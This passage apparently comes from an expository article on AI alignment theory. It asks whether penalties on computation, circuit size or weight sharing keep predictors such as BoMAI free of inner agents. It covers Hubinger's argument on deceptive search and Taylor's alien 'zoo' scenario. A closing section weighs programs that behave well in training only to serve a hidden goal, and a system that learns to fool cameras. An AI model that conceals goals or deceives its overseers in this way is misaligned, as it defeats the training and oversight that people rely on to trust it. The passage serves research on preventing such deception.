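| Program length | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Gates that derive the approximation | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Gates that use it to predict | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The universal prior favors the agents by 999,000 bits. A penalty on gates favors the harmless predictor by a billion gates.

Christiano doubted that a milder mixture of speed and simplicity would work. He thought the only good arguments applied when simplicity didn't matter at all, because that was the only case where one could rule out all reasoning inside the model. He added that the penalty has to be harsher the more computation the underlying physics takes.

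Even so, the smallest circuit might contain an agent. Christiano asked in 2018 whether minimal circuits are free of "daemons", agents that arise inside a system and pursue their own goals. The argument that they are resembles Cohen's comparison of algorithms A and B. An agent has to work out that predicting well serves its goals and then make the prediction, so a circuit that only makes the prediction should be smaller.

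Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that this fails for at least some tasks. A circuit can have an answer built in only if the answer doesn't depend on the input. If each input presents a new problem, the fastest method may be to search for a good strategy after seeing the problem. The search might find a strategy that performs well by pretending to share the circuit's purpose. His argument applies to BoMAI because an operator can ask questions nobody anticipated, and predicting an expert's reaction to an original answer may take real reasoning.

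A penalty on circuit size also leaves the problem of untried actions unsolved. The careful memory-register model would lose, because it needs extra gates to simulate the coming year. But the crude version, which predicts a reward of 1.0 for any attempt at tampering, doesn't need that simulation. It might also need fewer gates because it doesn't have to compute the operator's response. More generally, on-policy accuracy doesn't constrain a circuit's outputs for messages that nobody sends, so the smallest accurate circuit will give whatever outputs take the fewest gates. No agent would have chosen these errors to cause harm, but one of them could make manipulation look rewarding.

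Penalizing circuit size would greatly reduce accuracy. The standard way of converting a program into a circuit turns 10^15 steps into more than 10^15 gates, although a smaller circuit may exist. If the prior penalizes each gate by one bit, a circuit of that size needs at least 10^15 bits of evidence to overtake one that guesses at random. An operator typing ten characters a second, at 8 bits each, would take about 400,000 years to supply that evidence, and rougher models would lead until then.

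A prior based only on speed would be even worse, because it would favor a table of the data already seen, which takes almost no time to consult but can't predict new data.

An ordinary circuit also accepts inputs of only one fixed length, while BoMAI's history keeps growing. The designers would need either a new circuit for each length or a single circuit run repeatedly with some memory carried over. Repeated use would bring back some of the loops the penalty was supposed to exclude.

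### Networks without shared weights

Neural networks offer a more practical version of the same idea. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many networks reuse weights. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same set to every part of an image.

Sharing weights lets a network simulate a universe with few learned parameters. In Conway's Game of Life, every cell follows the same rule at every step, so a convolutional network needs to learn the rule only once. Without sharing, it would need a separate copy of the rule for each cell at each step. A grid of a million cells running for a thousand steps would require a billion copies, and the network would have to learn every one correctly.

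The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor reports in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that Christiano thought networks without weight sharing were probably benign. Taylor compares not sharing weights to severely penalizing computation, because each additional step needs its own correctly set weights. But Taylor expects a convolutional network large enough to simulate the Game of Life to have the same problem with simulated agents as the universal prior.

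This argument seems persuasive for agents that have to evolve inside a simulated world. It applies less to a small agent that training builds directly into the weights, or to errors on untried actions. The loss of accuracy is also serious, because a network that can't share weights has to learn the same fact again wherever it needs it. If it learns to recognize a word at the start of a message, it may not recognize that word at the end. Taylor suggested looking for a version of the argument that would cover networks with sharing, but didn't offer one.

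### Reasoning about aliens without simulating them

The penalties discussed so far disfavor agents mainly because simulating them takes resources. Taylor objected that a harmful model may not need to simulate agents.

In Taylor's example, people use a predictor to find out what somebody in a sealed room will write after a year of thinking. Aliens who want to influence those people could build "zoos", real planets very similar to Earth, and control what the person in the room on each planet writes. If most planets that match the predictor's data are zoos, it may predict that its next data will come from a zoo.

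A time penalty may count against this hypothesis less than it seems to, because a program could use the hypothesis without simulating a whole alien civilization and an Earth. People can consider whether they live in a simulation without simulating anything, and a program could likewise use general reasoning to estimate the chance that its data come from a zoo and what the aliens would want to write. Taylor argues that this reasoning could be both short and fast. It might use something like a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

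A commenter asked how the program would know what the aliens write without simulating them, and doubted that a model of an Earth under alien control could have more prior weight than a model of an ordinary Earth, unless the idea was to add up the weight of many different zoos.

The first question exposes a gap, because knowing that aliens might interfere isn't enough to predict a particular message, and a model that predicts vaguely would lose weight to one that predicts precisely. But the program could predict ordinary behavior almost everywhere and need only a rough idea of what the aliens want at the few moments that matter to them.

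BoMAI's MAP rule prevents harmful models in separate programs from combining their weight, but a single program that reasons about all the possible zoos would already have combined them.

Abstract reasoning would also be hard to exclude by penalizing memory, because the program could reason between episodes and copy only the conclusion to the bounded tape. A circuit penalty would work better against reasoning that always reaches the same conclusion, because a smaller circuit could hard-code the conclusion and omit the gates that derive it. But hard-coding the conclusion might take only a few gates.

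### Combining speed and simplicity

A related argument about trained AI systems suggests that the right mixture of speed and simplicity could discourage deception. It compares an honest program with two programs that behave well in training only because doing so serves a hidden goal. Suppose a description of what the trainers want takes 1,000 bits, the hidden goal takes 10 bits, and working out what the trainers want takes 100,000 steps.

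| Program | What it stores | Extra work on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | What the trainers want (1,000 bits) | None |
| Slow deceiver | The hidden goal (10 bits) | Works out what the trainers want (100,000 steps) |
| Fast deceiver | Both, plus a test for whether training is over (over 1,010 bits) | Runs the test |

The fast deceiver is both longer and slower than the honest program, so it loses under any mixture of length and time penalties. The slow deceiver is 990 bits shorter than the honest program, so it wins if only length is penalized. It loses if the penalty per step is more than about 0.01 bits, because the penalty for its extra steps then exceeds 990 bits.

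The argument applies only to systems that conceal a separate goal. One critic described a system trained to guard a diamond and judged by what cameras show. If it learns to fool the cameras, it is doing what training rewarded, and it has no hidden goal that would take extra time or space.

Critics also question whether a program can be separated into a general problem solver and a goal. In a real network, skills and goals may be so mixed together that nobody could swap one goal for another. Defenders reply that a hidden goal would still take some extra space or time, however the network represents it.

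The estimate of 100,000 extra steps is just as doubtful. An honest program may also have to study the situation to decide how to act, and that work might reveal most of what the trainers want. If the honest program needs 99,000 of those steps too, the slow deceiver takes only 1,000 extra. The penalty then has to exceed 0.99 bits per step, about a hundred times as much as before.

Defenders answer that if working out the trainers' wishes takes so little computation, the honest program can do it too and save nearly 1,000 bits. It would then need only an instruction to find out what the trainers want and do it. Critics respond that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and that this instruction might take more bits than some simple harmful goal. If so, the two programs would do almost the same work and differ mainly in the length of their goals, and no speed penalty could offset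 the harmful goal's shorter length.
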